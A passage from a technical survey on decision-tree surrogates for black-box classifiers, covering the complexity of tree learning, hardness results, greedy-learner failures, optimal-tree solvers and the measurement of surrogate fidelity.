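They fitted a version of the formula to running times on 16 datasets with 45 to 869 rows and 4 to 100 features. They considered the overhead negligible for most of these. In the longest run, the learner took about an hour and a half to build a binary tree with an average depth of 30 from 869 rows and 100 features. They described the factor of 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, as significant in that run.

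A tree grown from 869 rows cannot have a billion nodes. At most 868 of its nodes can divide any rows. Even if the learner also tested features that divided nothing, each internal node would need at least two rows, since a node with one row is pure. There could therefore be at most 434 internal nodes on a level and 43,400 on 100 levels. The formula is wrong for this run because it assumes that all leaves lie at the same depth, whereas many branches stop early in a real tree of that height on so few rows.

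A full binary tree of height 30 needs at least 2^30 rows to put one in every leaf. The exponential term does get that large with a dataset of that size, but it is no larger than the number of rows, m, so the bound stays polynomial. The parity rule on 20 features is an example. Its complete dataset has 1,048,576 rows, its tree has 1,048,575 internal nodes, and building the tree takes about 220 million look-ups according to Utgoff's sum.

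Utgoff had met the same problem when counting how many times ID3 calculates a feature's score, not how many rows it reads. With n features of b values each, a full tree requires on the order of b^n score calculations. Quinlan pointed out to Utgoff that a tree grown from m rows has at most m − 1 internal nodes, each requiring at most n score calculations, so the total is also at most n(m − 1). For 10,000 rows and 50 yes/no features, this lowers the limit from about 10^15 calculations to just under 500,000.

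Martin and Hirschberg's advice to prefer shallow trees still holds after this correction. The learner reads each row once per unused feature at every node on the row's path, so doubling the average depth can roughly double the work. Their shorter paper, *On the Complexity of Learning Decision Trees*, gives A²N as the time complexity of building a tree in most cases.

### What pruning adds

Simple pruning only replaces subtrees with single leaves. It passes each row down the tree once and counts the errors at each node, which takes time proportional to the number of rows times the height of the tree. For 10,000 rows and a height of at most 50, that is at most 500,000 steps, far fewer than it took to grow the tree.

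C4.5 also tries replacing a node with its largest branch, the one that receives the most rows, which Martin and Hirschberg call tree surgery. To judge the replacement, C4.5 has to send all the node's rows through that branch, including rows that previously went elsewhere. Martin and Hirschberg prove that for binary trees the time needed to evaluate these changes is between the order of N and the order of N × 2^H, where H is the height of the tree.

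Limiting the number of nodes does not keep the running time polynomial here, because the procedure visits the same nodes repeatedly. It evaluates a node's largest branch twice, once with the branch's own rows and once with all the node's rows. Each of those evaluations does the same one level further down. If the largest branch is also the deepest at every level, the procedure evaluates a node at depth 30 more than a billion times. A tree can reach that depth with only 100 rows if every test splits off a single row, so the running time can be exponential even for a small dataset.

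Running times were much better in practice. In 234 runs, Martin and Hirschberg found that the time for this step eventually grew by about 18% with each additional level of average height, or about 5-fold over ten levels and 160-fold over thirty. This kind of pruning at most doubled total learning time, and it did not improve accuracy. The choice of splitting score affected learning time more. On their slowest dataset, learning took ten hours with one score and 50 minutes with another because the slower score produced taller trees, although the number of leaves was about the same.

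An analyst who builds a surrogate can skip this step. A depth limit or simple pruning also gives a smaller tree, and both keep the running time polynomial. Martin and Hirschberg add that tree surgery has the same effect as simple pruning of a different tree with the same tests in another order.

### Sorting numerical features

The step of the derivation that limits depth by the number of features doesn't hold for numerical features, because a path can test the same feature more than once, for example income at $30,000 and again at $50,000. A tree built from m rows still has a depth of at most m − 1, because every useful test separates at least one row from the others.

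Scoring thresholds can also be slow, since a feature with a different value in every row has m − 1 of them. A naive learner treats each threshold as a separate yes/no feature, which turns n numerical features into about nm yes/no features. Replacing n with nm in the n²m bound gives n²m³, which is how Martin and Hirschberg get their figure of up to O(A²N³). For 10,000 rows and 50 features, this is 2.5 × 10^15, more than the number of possible inputs with 50 yes/no features. The formula is still polynomial, so a polynomial bound does not guarantee a short running time in practice.

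Their figure is higher than necessary, even for the naive method. Each level requires checking at most m rows against at most nm thresholds, and there are at most m − 1 levels, so nm³ is enough.

Sorting saves much more time. Once the rows are in order of income, the learner can start with all of them on the "above" side of the threshold and move them to the other side one at a time. Each move changes only a few counts, so the learner can score every threshold in a single pass through the rows. It doesn't have to sort again at every node, because removing rows from a sorted list leaves the rest in order. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) describes a rule learner that uses this and sorts each feature only once, before it starts to grow the tree.

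scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the documentation for the library's version of CART, gives costs for both approaches. If the learner sorts at every node, the documentation's worst-case figure is n × m² × log(m). It states that scikit-learn instead keeps track of the order of the rows, which brings the cost down to n × m × log(m). Both figures are for balanced trees, in which each test divides the rows roughly in half. With 10,000 rows, such a tree needs only about 13 or 14 levels to isolate every row.

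*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* notes that trees can be unbalanced, with the depth of a tree with L leaves ranging from about log(L) to about L. If each test splits off a single row, the tree has up to m − 1 levels. Even if the data is sorted only once, scanning each level takes up to nm steps, so the general bound for numerical features is O(nm²).

| Method | Bound | Value for m = 10,000 and n = 50 |
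|---|---|---|
| A separate yes/no feature for each threshold | n²m³ | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| The same, with depth limited to m − 1 | nm³ | 5 × 10^13 |
| Sorting at every node, each charged for all rows | nm² log2(m) | 6.6 × 10^10 |
| Sorting once, any tree | nm² | 5 × 10^9 |
| Sorting once, balanced tree | nm log2(m) | 6.6 million |

These figures are orders of magnitude, since the formulas leave out constant factors. Storing the sorted orders also requires memory for about one entry per row for each feature, or 500,000 entries in this example.

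### The cost of the labels

None of these figures includes the black box. Before the tree-building starts, the analyst has to submit all m rows to κ, and if one answer takes time t, the whole job takes

```
m × t + O(n²m)        (yes/no features)
```

The total is polynomial if κ classifies each input in polynomial time, as trained classifiers usually do. But the labelling time, m × t, is often the larger part. Suppose κ is a random forest of 200 trees, each with a depth of 20. Classifying one input takes up to 4,000 comparisons, so classifying 10,000 takes up to 40 million, compared with 25 million look-ups for the surrogate. If κ is a commercial model that takes two seconds per query and accepts one query at a time, labelling takes more than five and a half hours, while building the tree still takes less than a second. Human black boxes are slower still. In the study of salivary gland tumours,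 six examiners had to give 149 verdicts each before anyone could fit a tree to them.

Once the classifier's labels are stored, the analyst can try other depth limits, splitting scores or pruning methods without querying the classifier again.

Adding new rows later also takes little computation if the analyst rebuilds the tree once per batch. Utgoff calculates that rebuilding it after every new row takes up to n(n + 1)/2 × m(m + 1)/2 look-ups, which is about 64 billion for a dataset that grows to 10,000 rows (n) with 50 features (m). Rebuilding after every thousand rows takes about 70 million. Utgoff's own algorithm, ID5R, instead rearranges the existing tree after each new row and produces the same tree that ID3 would have built.

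ID3 also rebuilds the tree repeatedly when it uses a window. Each round adds at least one row to the window, so there are at most m rounds, and the total cost for yes/no features is O(n²m²). In Quinlan's experience the cost was lower, and over several rounds it still seemed proportional to rows times features times nodes.

### Polynomial in the rows supplied

The bound is polynomial in m and n, the dimensions of the dataset, but it does not limit how many rows the analyst needs. If the tree must provably agree with κ on every possible input, D must contain the entire feature space, so m becomes 2^n and the n²m bound becomes n² × 2^n.

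No algorithm can avoid this if it can only query κ. Suppose an algorithm stops after querying every input except one. A second black box could match κ on every queried input and differ on the last. The algorithm would build the same tree for both, so it would be wrong about one of them. Amgoud and colleagues similarly note that finding explanations of a black box that hold over the whole feature space takes exponential time.

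With 20 yes/no features, it is practical to query a fast black box on all of the roughly one million possible inputs, and the resulting tree has 100% fidelity on them. With 50 features, querying every input would take almost 36 years at a million queries per second. The dataset of 10,000 rows covers about one in every 110 billion of those inputs. A tree consistent with the dataset takes a fraction of a second to build, but it is certain to match κ only on the inputs in the dataset.

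## Why the tree may be far from the smallest one

An ID3-style learner needs at most n²m look-ups to build a consistent tree, but it does not search for a small one. CART's tree for the 14 Saturday mornings, for example, was larger than necessary. Depending on the black box, the greedy tree can be anything from the smallest possible to many thousands of times larger. Extra tests make a surrogate harder to read and can mislead readers into thinking that κ uses features it ignores.

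Three tasks are easy to confuse here:

- Finding any tree that agrees with κ on every row of D takes polynomial time.
- Finding the smallest such tree is NP-hard.
- Finding a small tree that agrees with κ on most inputs, including inputs outside D, is also NP-hard in general. Faster algorithms exist if every possible input is equally likely, which is called the uniform distribution.

Most of the theory measures size in leaves, so s below is the number of leaves in the smallest suitable tree. The error ε is the share of inputs on which the surrogate may disagree with κ, so an error of 0.1 means a fidelity of 90%. Logarithms are to base 2.

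### The smallest consistent tree

Hyafil and Rivest (1976) proved the classic hardness result in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete*. *Optimum Binary Search Trees on the Hierarchical Memory Model* (2008) restates their problem as follows. Given a set of objects and a list of yes/no tests, find a tree that identifies every object with the fewest tests on average. The decision version is to determine whether some tree has path lengths that add up to at most a given number k. This version is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and a proposed tree can be checked in polynomial time. It stays NP-hard even if each test is true of at most three objects.

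In a surrogate, the objects would be the rows of D and the tests would be the features. But Hyafil and Rivest require a separate leaf for every object, as if κ gave each row its own class. Every tree in which each test separates some objects then has m leaves and m − 1 internal nodes, and only the path lengths vary. Their theorem is therefore about average depth, and it does not directly cover the usual case, where the black box has two classes and the analyst wants few nodes.

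Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) show in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard even if κ is itself a decision tree that the analyst can read in full, and even if the new tree has to agree with κ only on a small given set of inputs.

The proof treats each yes/no feature as a town and has κ answer "yes" if exactly two towns are marked and a road joins them, and "no" otherwise. In any tree that matches κ, the path followed by the input with no towns marked must test at least one end of every road. If it tested neither end of some road, marking just those two towns would lead to the same leaf, although κ's answer would change. A short path therefore requires a small set of towns that includes at least one end of every road. Finding the smallest such set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

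With r roads, n towns and a smallest covering set of k towns, the smallest tree has between k + r and k + r + rn leaves. That range is too wide to determine k, so Koch and colleagues enlarge the function until the extra rn leaves become negligible. They then find a small set of inputs that is enough to force the tree to be large. Querying κ does not help, because anyone with the road map can already work out its answer to every input.

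The problem remains hard even if a somewhat larger tree is acceptable. *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) proves that it is NP-hard to find a tree within any constant factor of the smallest, such as ten times its size, even if the tree may disagree with κ on a small fixed share of inputs.

Depth is easier to control than size. *Decision Trees for Function Evaluation* (2013) gives an algorithm whose trees have average and worst-case numbers of tests that are both within a factor of order log m of the best possible. An analyst might prefer to minimise the number of different tests in the tree, so that readers have fewer features to think about. *Truth Table Minimization of Computational Models* (2013) shows that this is also NP-hard when the available tests come from a given list.

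### A rule that greedy learners cannot see

NP-hardness does not say how a particular learner goes wrong. For ID3, the simplest failure involves only two features. Suppose an online shop's fraud filter κ compares the country of the card with the country of delivery and flags any order where only one of them is domestic:

| Card is domestic | Address is domestic | κ's answer |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | pass |
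| yes | no | flag |
| no | yes | flag |
| no | no | pass |

This is the parity rule for two features. The filter also receives 18 other yes/no features, which don't affect its output. The smallest tree tests the card at the root and the address on both branches, so it has three internal nodes.

Let D contain all 2^20 inputs. The filter flags half of the orders with a domestic card and half of those with a foreign card, so the card has an information gain of zero. The same is true of the address and each of the 18 irrelevant features, so the learner has no basis for choosing its first test. If it picks an irrelevant feature, the same tie occurs in both branches with one feature fewer. Once it tests the card or the address, the other has a gain of 1 bit, and testing it completes the branch.

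In the worst case, the learner tests all 18 irrelevant features first, and the tree has 1,048,575 internal nodes. If the learner breaks ties at random at each node, the tree has about 22,000 internal nodes on average. Training on a sample of the inputs would not solve the problem. The gains would no longer be exactly zero, but they would differ only by chance.

In *Top-down induction of decision trees*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019) describe this failure for all "impurity-based" learners, including ID3, C4.5 and CART, which choose the split that most reduces a score such as entropy or Gini. When the label is the parity of two of n features, any of these learners may build a tree with on the order of 2ⁿ leaves before it does better than guessing, whichever score it uses.

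The failure depends on balanced inputs. Suppose 70% of cards and, independently, 70% of addresses are domestic. The filter then flags 30% of orders with a domestic card and 70% of those with a foreign one, and the card's gain rises from 0 to 0.10 bits. In *On the Optimality of Trees Generated by ID3*, Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach (2019) cite their related theorem that ID3 can learn κ in polynomial time if κ depends on only about log n of the n features, and the features are independent with slightly perturbed probabilities. An analyst who suspects a parity can therefore query κ on unbalanced inputs.

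Another remedy is to score features in groups. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion*, raise a feature's score for every small set of features that contains it and whose parity is correlated with the class. Larger sets add less to the score. The card and the address together determine the filter's answer, so both score well, while the irrelevant features score zero. The learner needs only labelled random inputs, and its guarantee covers every κ on yes/no features under the uniform distribution. The computation needed for scoring grows roughly as n to the power of the largest set size. Scoring pairs takes little computation, since 50 features form only 1,225 of them, but the proof needs larger sets.

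### Black boxes that respond in one direction

One could object that few real classifiers behave like a parity function. Many are closer to being monotone, meaning that changing a feature in a given direction can move the class only one way. For example, a higher income may turn a refusal into an approval, but never an approval into a refusal.

Greedy learners look more promising when κ is monotone. A feature's influence is the probability that changing that feature alone changes κ's output. Blanc, Lange and Tan prove that, for a monotone κ and uniform inputs, the feature with the highest gain at a node is always the most influential one, whichever impurity score the learner uses. Fiat and Pechyony had conjectured in 2004 that greedy trees for monotone functions are never far from minimal. Lee suggested in 2009 that their size might at least stay polynomial in s and 1/ε if some error is allowed.

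Blanc and colleagues disproved both conjectures. Their results assume yes/no features, uniform inputs and exactly computed gains, so sampling error plays no part:

- For exact agreement on all inputs, there is a monotone κ whose smallest tree has a number of leaves s proportional to n, while the greedy tree has at least 2^(cs) leaves for some constant c > 0.
- For approximate agreement, take any error ε between 0 and 1/2 and any s up to about 2^(n^(4/5)). There is a monotone κ with an s-leaf tree for which every impurity-based learner needs at least about s^((log s)^(1/4)) leaves to reach error ε.

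The word "about" hides constants and smaller factors in the exponent. The bound for approximate agreement is superpolynomial, so it eventually exceeds any fixed power of s, but its exponent grows very slowly. Ignoring the hidden factors, the exponent reaches 2 when s is 65,536 and 3 when s is 2^81. The theorem rules out a general polynomial guarantee, but it is no reason to expect a needlessly large tree when a ten-leaf tree could describe the black box. The exponential bound for exact agreement is more worrying, although a tree fitted to a dataset never needs more than m − 1 internal nodes.

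The lower bound is worse when κ is only close to a small tree, which is the more realistic case for a neural network. *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2020) gives a monotone κ for which some s-leaf tree agrees with κ on at least 99% of uniformly random inputs, but every impurity-based learner must grow at least about s^(log s) leaves to agree on even 51%. For s = 32, that is about 34 million leaves, again ignoring hidden factors.

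The same paper also proves that, for any monotone κ and uniform inputs, a greedy tree with about s^((log s)/ε²) leaves has an error at most ε above that of the best s-leaf tree. The theorem holds for every common impurity score, and a version of it covers numerical features. But for s = 32 and ε = 0.1 the formula gives 32^500 leaves, so the guarantee doesn't cover any tree that anyone could build.

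The follow-up paper *Estimating decision tree learnability with polylogarithmic sample complexity* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) is closer to practical use. It proves that a learner can score each split on a small random batch of rows and keep the guarantee for monotone functions. It also shows that labelling a small part of the dataset is enough to estimate the error of the tree this learner would build. An analyst could use this estimate to decide whether a greedy surrogate is worth building when κ is slow or expensive to query.

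### Where greedy learners do well

Kearns and Mansour proved the oldest general guarantee for greedy trees in the 1990s. They assumed that at every node some feature predicts the class at least slightly better than chance after the inputs there are reweighted to make the classes equally common. Each split then makes some progress, and the error eventually falls to any desired level. They treated the tree as a form of boosting, which combines many weak predictors into a strong one. The assumption fails for a parity because no single feature beats chance at the root.

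Brutzkus and colleagues point out that this guarantee requires at least (1/ε)^128 nodes, which is 10^128 for a fidelity of 90%. The guarantee also does not compare the greedy tree with the smallest one.

Fiat and Pechyony proved that when inputs are uniformly distributed, greedy learners build an exact tree of the smallest possible size for two families of functions. The first is linear threshold functions, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff, as a credit scorecard does. The second is read-once DNF formulas, which list alternatives and use each feature only once, such as "high income and no debts, or a guarantor".

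Even the smallest tree can be very large. Suppose κ approves an applicant who meets at least 11 of 21 equally weighted criteria. A path can end only when 11 criteria are known to be met or 11 are known not to be met, so the tree has 705,432 leaves regardless of the order in which it tests them. Greedy learning is therefore optimal here, but the tree is too large to read, even though the rule fits in one sentence. A decision diagram, in which branches can merge again, needs only 121 internal nodes, one for each possible combination of the numbers of criteria met and not met so far. Vidal and Ferry note that such diagrams can express counting rules and parities for which a tree would need exponentially many leaves.

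Analysts usually stop growing a surrogate tree long before it matches the black box exactly, so the quality of the partly grown tree matters more to them. Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach compared the greedy tree with the best possible tree that has the same number of internal nodes, at each such number. They studied TopDown, Kearns and Mansour's variant of ID3, which weights the gain at each leaf by the share of inputs that reach that leaf and always splits the leaf with the largest weighted gain.

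TopDown's tree provably has the lowest possible error at every size in two cases. In the first, κ requires several conditions to hold at once and the features are independent. In the second, κ is a read-once formula with two alternatives and the inputs are uniformly distributed. Both proofs assume that the probabilities are known exactly.

In experiments with other read-once formulas, TopDown stayed close to the optimum, while BestFirst, another widely used variant, did not. The order in which a learner splits leaves does not affect a fully grown tree, but it does matter if the analyst limits the tree to ten nodes.

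### What queries to the black box add

A learner that can query κ can test a feature's influence directly, by changing that feature in an input and checking whether the answer changes, instead of inferring it from correlations. In the fraud filter, the card and the address each have an influence of 1 and the other 18 features have an influence of 0, so the learner can easily detect the parity that defeats information gain.

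Blanc, Lange and Tan's 2019 paper analyses a greedy learner that splits on influence. At each step it finds the most influential feature at every leaf, multiplies that feature's influence by the probability of reaching the leaf, and splits the leaf with the highest product. If some s-leaf tree matches κ exactly and the inputs are uniform, this learner reaches error ε with at most s^O(log(s/ε) log(1/ε)) leaves. The paper also gives functions for which the learner needs at least about s^(log s) leaves, so the bound cannot be improved to a polynomial in s.

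*Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to product distributions, in which features are independent but need not be balanced. This version does not require s in advance. Its bound depends on the depth and average depth of the best tree, and is as loose as the others. If the best tree is a full tree with eight leaves, the bound at an error of 0.1 allows about 8 trillion leaves. With 20 yes/no features, even a tree with a separate leaf for every possible input would have only about a million.

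For decades, new algorithms have been compared with one that Ehrenfeucht and Haussler published in 1989. It builds the tree from the bottom up and searches through all trees of low rank, a measure of how bushy a tree is. A tree with s leaves has a rank of at most log s. With n features, the search takes n^O(log s) steps, which is quasi-polynomial. For 50 features and an exponent of exactly log₂ s, this is about 6 million steps when s = 16 and 10^17 when s = 1,024.

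The algorithm needs only labelled random inputs, which can come from any distribution. However, it assumes that some s-leaf tree matches κ exactly, and the tree it returns can have as many as n^O(log s) leaves. Koch and colleagues reported in 2024 that nobody since 1989 had found an efficient algorithm that returns smaller trees in this general setting.

An algorithm can do much better if it can query the classifier and the inputs are uniformly distributed. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) give such an algorithm in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*. It returns a tree with at most s leaves whose error is at most ε above that of the best s-leaf tree. If s is polynomial in n and ε is not too small, it takes n^O(log log n) steps. They call this almost polynomial because log log n grows very slowly, reaching only 5 when n is about 4 billion.

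Their algorithm tries several candidate features at each node instead of only the most influential one. The proof uses the fact that one can prune any s-leaf tree so that every remaining test has an influence of at least τ at its node, while changing the tree's answer on at most a fraction τ × log s of inputs. The influences of all features in an s-leaf tree add up to at most log s, so no more than (log s)/τ features can have an influence of at least τ at any node.

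Setting τ to ε/log s keeps the loss within ε and leaves at most (log s)²/ε candidate features. For s = 16 and ε = 0.1, that is 160 features, which narrows the search considerably if κ has 10,000 features but not at all if it has 50. This calculation applies when κ is an s-leaf tree. For other black boxes, the algorithm uses a smoothed version of influence.

The main guarantees compare as follows, with "about" again hiding smaller factors:

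| Learner | Which κ | Inputs | Source of labels | Leaves in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any impurity-based learner | monotone | uniform | random inputs | about s^((log s)/ε²) |
| Greedy, scoring sets of features | any | uniform | random inputs | about s^((log s)²/ε²) |
| Greedy, splitting on influence | exactly an s-leaf tree | uniform | queries | s^O(log(s/ε) log(1/ε)) |
| Ehrenfeucht and Haussler | exactly an s-leaf tree | any distribution | random inputs | n^O(log s) |
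| Several candidates per node | any | uniform | queries | s |

*Open Problem* (2022) asks for an algorithm that achieves the last row in fully polynomial time. It also explains that queries matter because any learner that relies only on statistics of the labelled data, as ID3 does with its counts, needs at least about n^(log s) such statistics in the worst case.

*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) combines the 2021 algorithm with a check of whether the inputs are close enough to uniformly distributed for the algorithm's guarantee to hold. The combined method takes quasi-polynomial time, (n/ε)^O(log(s/ε)).

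Such a check is useful because real inputs are rarely uniform. Loan applicants with high incomes, for example, are more likely to own homes, and many combinations of features never occur. Without an assumption about the distribution, queries help much less. Koch and colleagues proved in 2023 that even with queries, it is NP-hard to find an s-leaf tree within a certain constant error of κ over an arbitrary distribution. This holds even when such a tree exists and s is only proportional to n. The fastest known algorithm for this strict version of the problem takes time exponential in n.

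These results concern computing time, and the number of queries can be small even when the computation is hard. *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (2026) considers m given points with n numerical features and a classifier κ that is a tree with k leaves and k classes. Its algorithm learns κ's label for every point with 2^O(k) × (n + log m) queries. Having a hundred times more points adds less than 7 to the term in brackets. The factor 2^O(k) limits the method to trees with few leaves, and the result does not cover the common case of a two-class tree with many leaves.

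### Computing the best tree for a dataset

An analyst may still be able to find the best tree for a particular dataset, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Solvers for optimal decision trees normally use true classes as labels, but they work just as well with κ's predictions. Vidal and Ferry divide these solvers into two families.

One family of solvers translates the task into a general optimisation problem. In a formulation that Vidal and Ferry present in detail, the analyst fixes the depth of the tree, and yes/no variables record which feature each node tests and which class each leaf predicts. Other variables route each row from the root to a leaf, and a row can complete its route only if the leaf's class matches the row's label. The solver maximises the number of completed routes. If the labels come from κ, this number divided by m is the surrogate's fidelity on D.

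The other family uses dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and stores the answer. Each subproblem is to find the best subtree for the rows that satisfy certain conditions, such as "missed a payment" and "income above $30,000". Paths that test the same conditions in different orders share one subproblem.

With 50 yes/no features and a depth limit of 4, there are at most 161,801 subproblems, because the lowest splits have three conditions above them. A depth limit of 10 raises the maximum to about 1.4 trillion. Solvers such as DL8.5, GOSDT and MurTree skip many of these subproblems by proving early that a branch cannot lead to a better tree. The search is still much easier for shallow trees, which are also the ones people can read.

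Vidal and Ferry report that several studies found optimal trees a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones. The trees in those studies predicted true classes rather than a black box's outputs, so the gain in fidelity for a surrogate could differ. The optimal tree is also optimal only for the rows in D, and a different set of queries may have a different best tree.

Searching for an optimal tree also helps explain low fidelity. When a small greedy tree has low fidelity, κ may be too complicated for any tree of that size, or the greedy algorithm may have missed a better tree. Greedy fitting alone cannot show, for instance, whether a different ten-node tree would have described Renard and colleagues' random forest better. A solver that finishes its search proves that no tree within the size limit agrees with κ on more rows of D than the one it returns.

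If a full search takes too long, a partial search may be enough. The SPLIT method optimises the upper levels of the tree exactly and uses greedy splits near the leaves. Vidal and Ferry describe its trees as near-optimal and much faster to compute. An exact search over just two levels would find the fraud filter's rule. Another method, BLOSSOM, can be stopped at any time and returns the best tree it has found so far.

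### Using the inside of the black box

An analyst who can read κ's code or weights has more information than queries provide, but the general problem stays hard. *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2022) studies an algorithm that receives a complete description of κ and of the input distribution, with a guarantee that some s-leaf tree matches κ on that distribution. The algorithm may return a tree of any size with an error of at most 1/n. The paper shows that for s = n it still needs at least about n^(log log n) steps. The proof assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that even randomised algorithms need exponential time to decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied.

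Better results are possible if κ is given in a convenient form, such as a read-once branching program (a decision diagram that tests each feature at most once on any path). For such forms, Mehta and Raghavan's *Decision Tree Approximations of Boolean Functions* gives an algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time. It finds a tree that approximates κ as closely as desired and is no larger than the smallest tree that computes κ exactly.

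Thibaut Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer showed in 2020 how to compute a single tree of minimum size that gives the same answer as a random forest, or another collection of trees, on every possible input. No method can guarantee this 100% fidelity from a sample of queries. Vidal and Schiffer's algorithm uses the thresholds in the original trees to divide the feature space into a finite number of cells, then applies dynamic programming to regions made of these cells. The problem is NP-hard, so the computation can become too slow for large collections, and even the smallest exact tree may be too large to read.

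Neural networks have no such thresholds to read, but Enric Boix-Adsera's 2024 theory of distillation uses their internal activations instead. It assumes that κ behaves like a small tree and that the conditions along the tree's paths, such as "missed a payment and has no guarantor", can be computed as weighted sums of the activations. If so, an algorithm can efficiently test which candidate conditions the network represents and assemble those into a tree. The assumption is a version of the linear representation hypothesis from research on how networks store information, and an analyst would have to check that it holds for the network in question.

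## What a fidelity score measures and what it leaves unknown

Unless analysts can inspect κ's internals or query it on every possible input, they can check a surrogate's fidelity on only some inputs. A fidelity score of 95% may refer to the rows of D, the applicants a bank expects next year or every possible applicant, and the same tree can score very differently on each.

### Three fidelity figures for one tree

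```
Fidelity on D:                    F_D   = (number of rows x in D with σ(x) = κ(x)) / m
Fidelity under a distribution P:  F_P   = probability that σ(x) = κ(x) when x is drawn from P
Fidelity over the feature space:  F_all = (number of possible inputs x with σ(x) = κ(x))

/ (number of possible inputs)
```

A distribution P gives the probability of each input, for example among next year's applicants. F_all is the special case of F_P in which every possible input is equally likely. It includes combinations that may never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, so a low F_all can be harmless. F_P is usually more important, but it can't be interpreted unless the analyst specifies P. *Context-Adaptive Inference* includes this choice in its notation by defining a surrogate's faithfulness on a stated "use set" of inputs.

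An example from Amgoud and colleagues shows how far the figures can differ. Their κ, like the fraud filter, computes exclusive-or, returning 1 when exactly one of its two features is 1. D contains only two of the four possible inputs.

| f1 | f2 | κ | In D? | Surrogate σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no | 1 |

In D, f1 is always 0, so it has no information gain, while f2 separates the two classes perfectly. ID3 tests f2 once and stops. The tree agrees with κ on both rows of D and on two of the four possible inputs, so F_D is 100% and F_all is 50%. F_P is the probability under P that f1 is 0, which can be anything from 0% to 100%.

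If the analyst adds the input (1, 0) to D, ID3 needs two tests and its tree is right on three of the four inputs. F_all reaches 100% only when D also contains the fourth row.

### Estimating fidelity on fresh inputs

F_D is a poor estimate of F_P because the learner fitted the tree to D. To estimate F_P, the analyst draws k new inputs from P after the tree is finished, queries κ on each and counts how often the tree agrees with κ. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023), for example, reports fidelity on both training and test data.

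Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the share of matches F̂ is likely to be from F_P:

```
Pr(|F̂ − F_P| ≥ t)  ≤  2 × exp(−2kt²)
```

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin of error at 95% confidence:

```
t = √( ln(40) / (2k) )
```

For 1,000 inputs, t is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. If σ and κ agree on 940 of them, F_P lies between 89.7% and 98.3% with at least 95% confidence. With 100 inputs the margin is 13.6 points, and a margin of one point requires about 18,400 inputs. The formula doesn't include the number of features or the size of the tree, so 1,000 inputs give the same margin for 50 features as for five.

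The inequality covers the worst case, and the margin is smaller when disagreements are rare. If σ and κ agree on all 1,000 inputs, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most 0.3% of inputs from P. κ could still have a rule that affects only one applicant in 10,000, since a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such applicant.

The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, but consecutive months of economic data, for example, are not. It also assumes that the analyst didn't use the inputs to choose the tree. An analyst who compares 20 trees on the same 1,000 inputs and keeps the best one needs a margin that holds for all 20 at once. Replacing 40 with 800 in the formula widens the margin to 5.8 points. Testing the chosen tree on 1,000 new inputs brings it back to 4.3.

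### When one class dominates

If κ refuses 3% of applicants, a tree with a single leaf, "approve", has a fidelity of 97%. Yet it does not explain any of the refusals, which are the decisions most likely to need explaining. The table compares the single-leaf tree with a larger one on 1,000 fresh applicants, of whom κ approves 970 and refuses 30.

| | Single leaf | Larger tree |
|---|---|---|
| Matches among κ's 970 approvals | 970 | 954 |
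| Matches among κ's 30 refusals | 0 | 20 |
| Fidelity | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| Fidelity on κ's approvals | 100% | 98.4% |
| Fidelity on κ's refusals | 0% | 66.7% |
| Share of the tree's refusals that κ also refuses | no refusals | 55.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

The overall scores differ by less than half a point, even though the larger tree reproduces two thirds of the refusals and the single leaf reproduces none. Reporting fidelity separately for each class shows this difference in refusals. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists this as a method for imbalanced data.

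Estimating fidelity on a rare class takes more queries. With 30 refusals in the sample, the margin of error for the 66.7% fidelity is about 25 points. Reducing it to 4.3 points would take 1,000 refusals, or about 33,000 applicants.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two rows of the table, the share of κ's refusals that the tree reproduces and the share of the tree's refusals that match κ's. For the larger tree it is 0.61. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) measures the fidelity of surrogate trees this way on held-out inputs, treating κ's answers as correct. CART surrogates for neural networks trained on medical data scored 0.949 on a breast cancer dataset and 0.820 on a prostate cancer dataset with only 97 rows. An F1 score depends on the class it is computed for. The single leaf, for example, scores 0 for refusals and 0.985 for approvals.

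Cohen's kappa, which has nothing to do with the black box κ, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

```
Cohen's kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
```

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if σ and κ assigned each class at their current rates but independently of each other. The larger tree refuses 36 applicants and approves 964, so p_e is 0.97 × 0.964 + 0.03 × 0.036 = 0.936. Its kappa is (0.974 − 0.936) / (1 − 0.936), or about 0.59. For the single leaf, p_e and p_o are both 0.97, so its kappa is 0.

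Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a ranking. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic classifiers that judged whether language models' written reasoning was faithful. They agreed on 82.3% of cases of one type, with a kappa of 0.35, and on 80.8% of cases of another type, with a higher kappa of 0.42.

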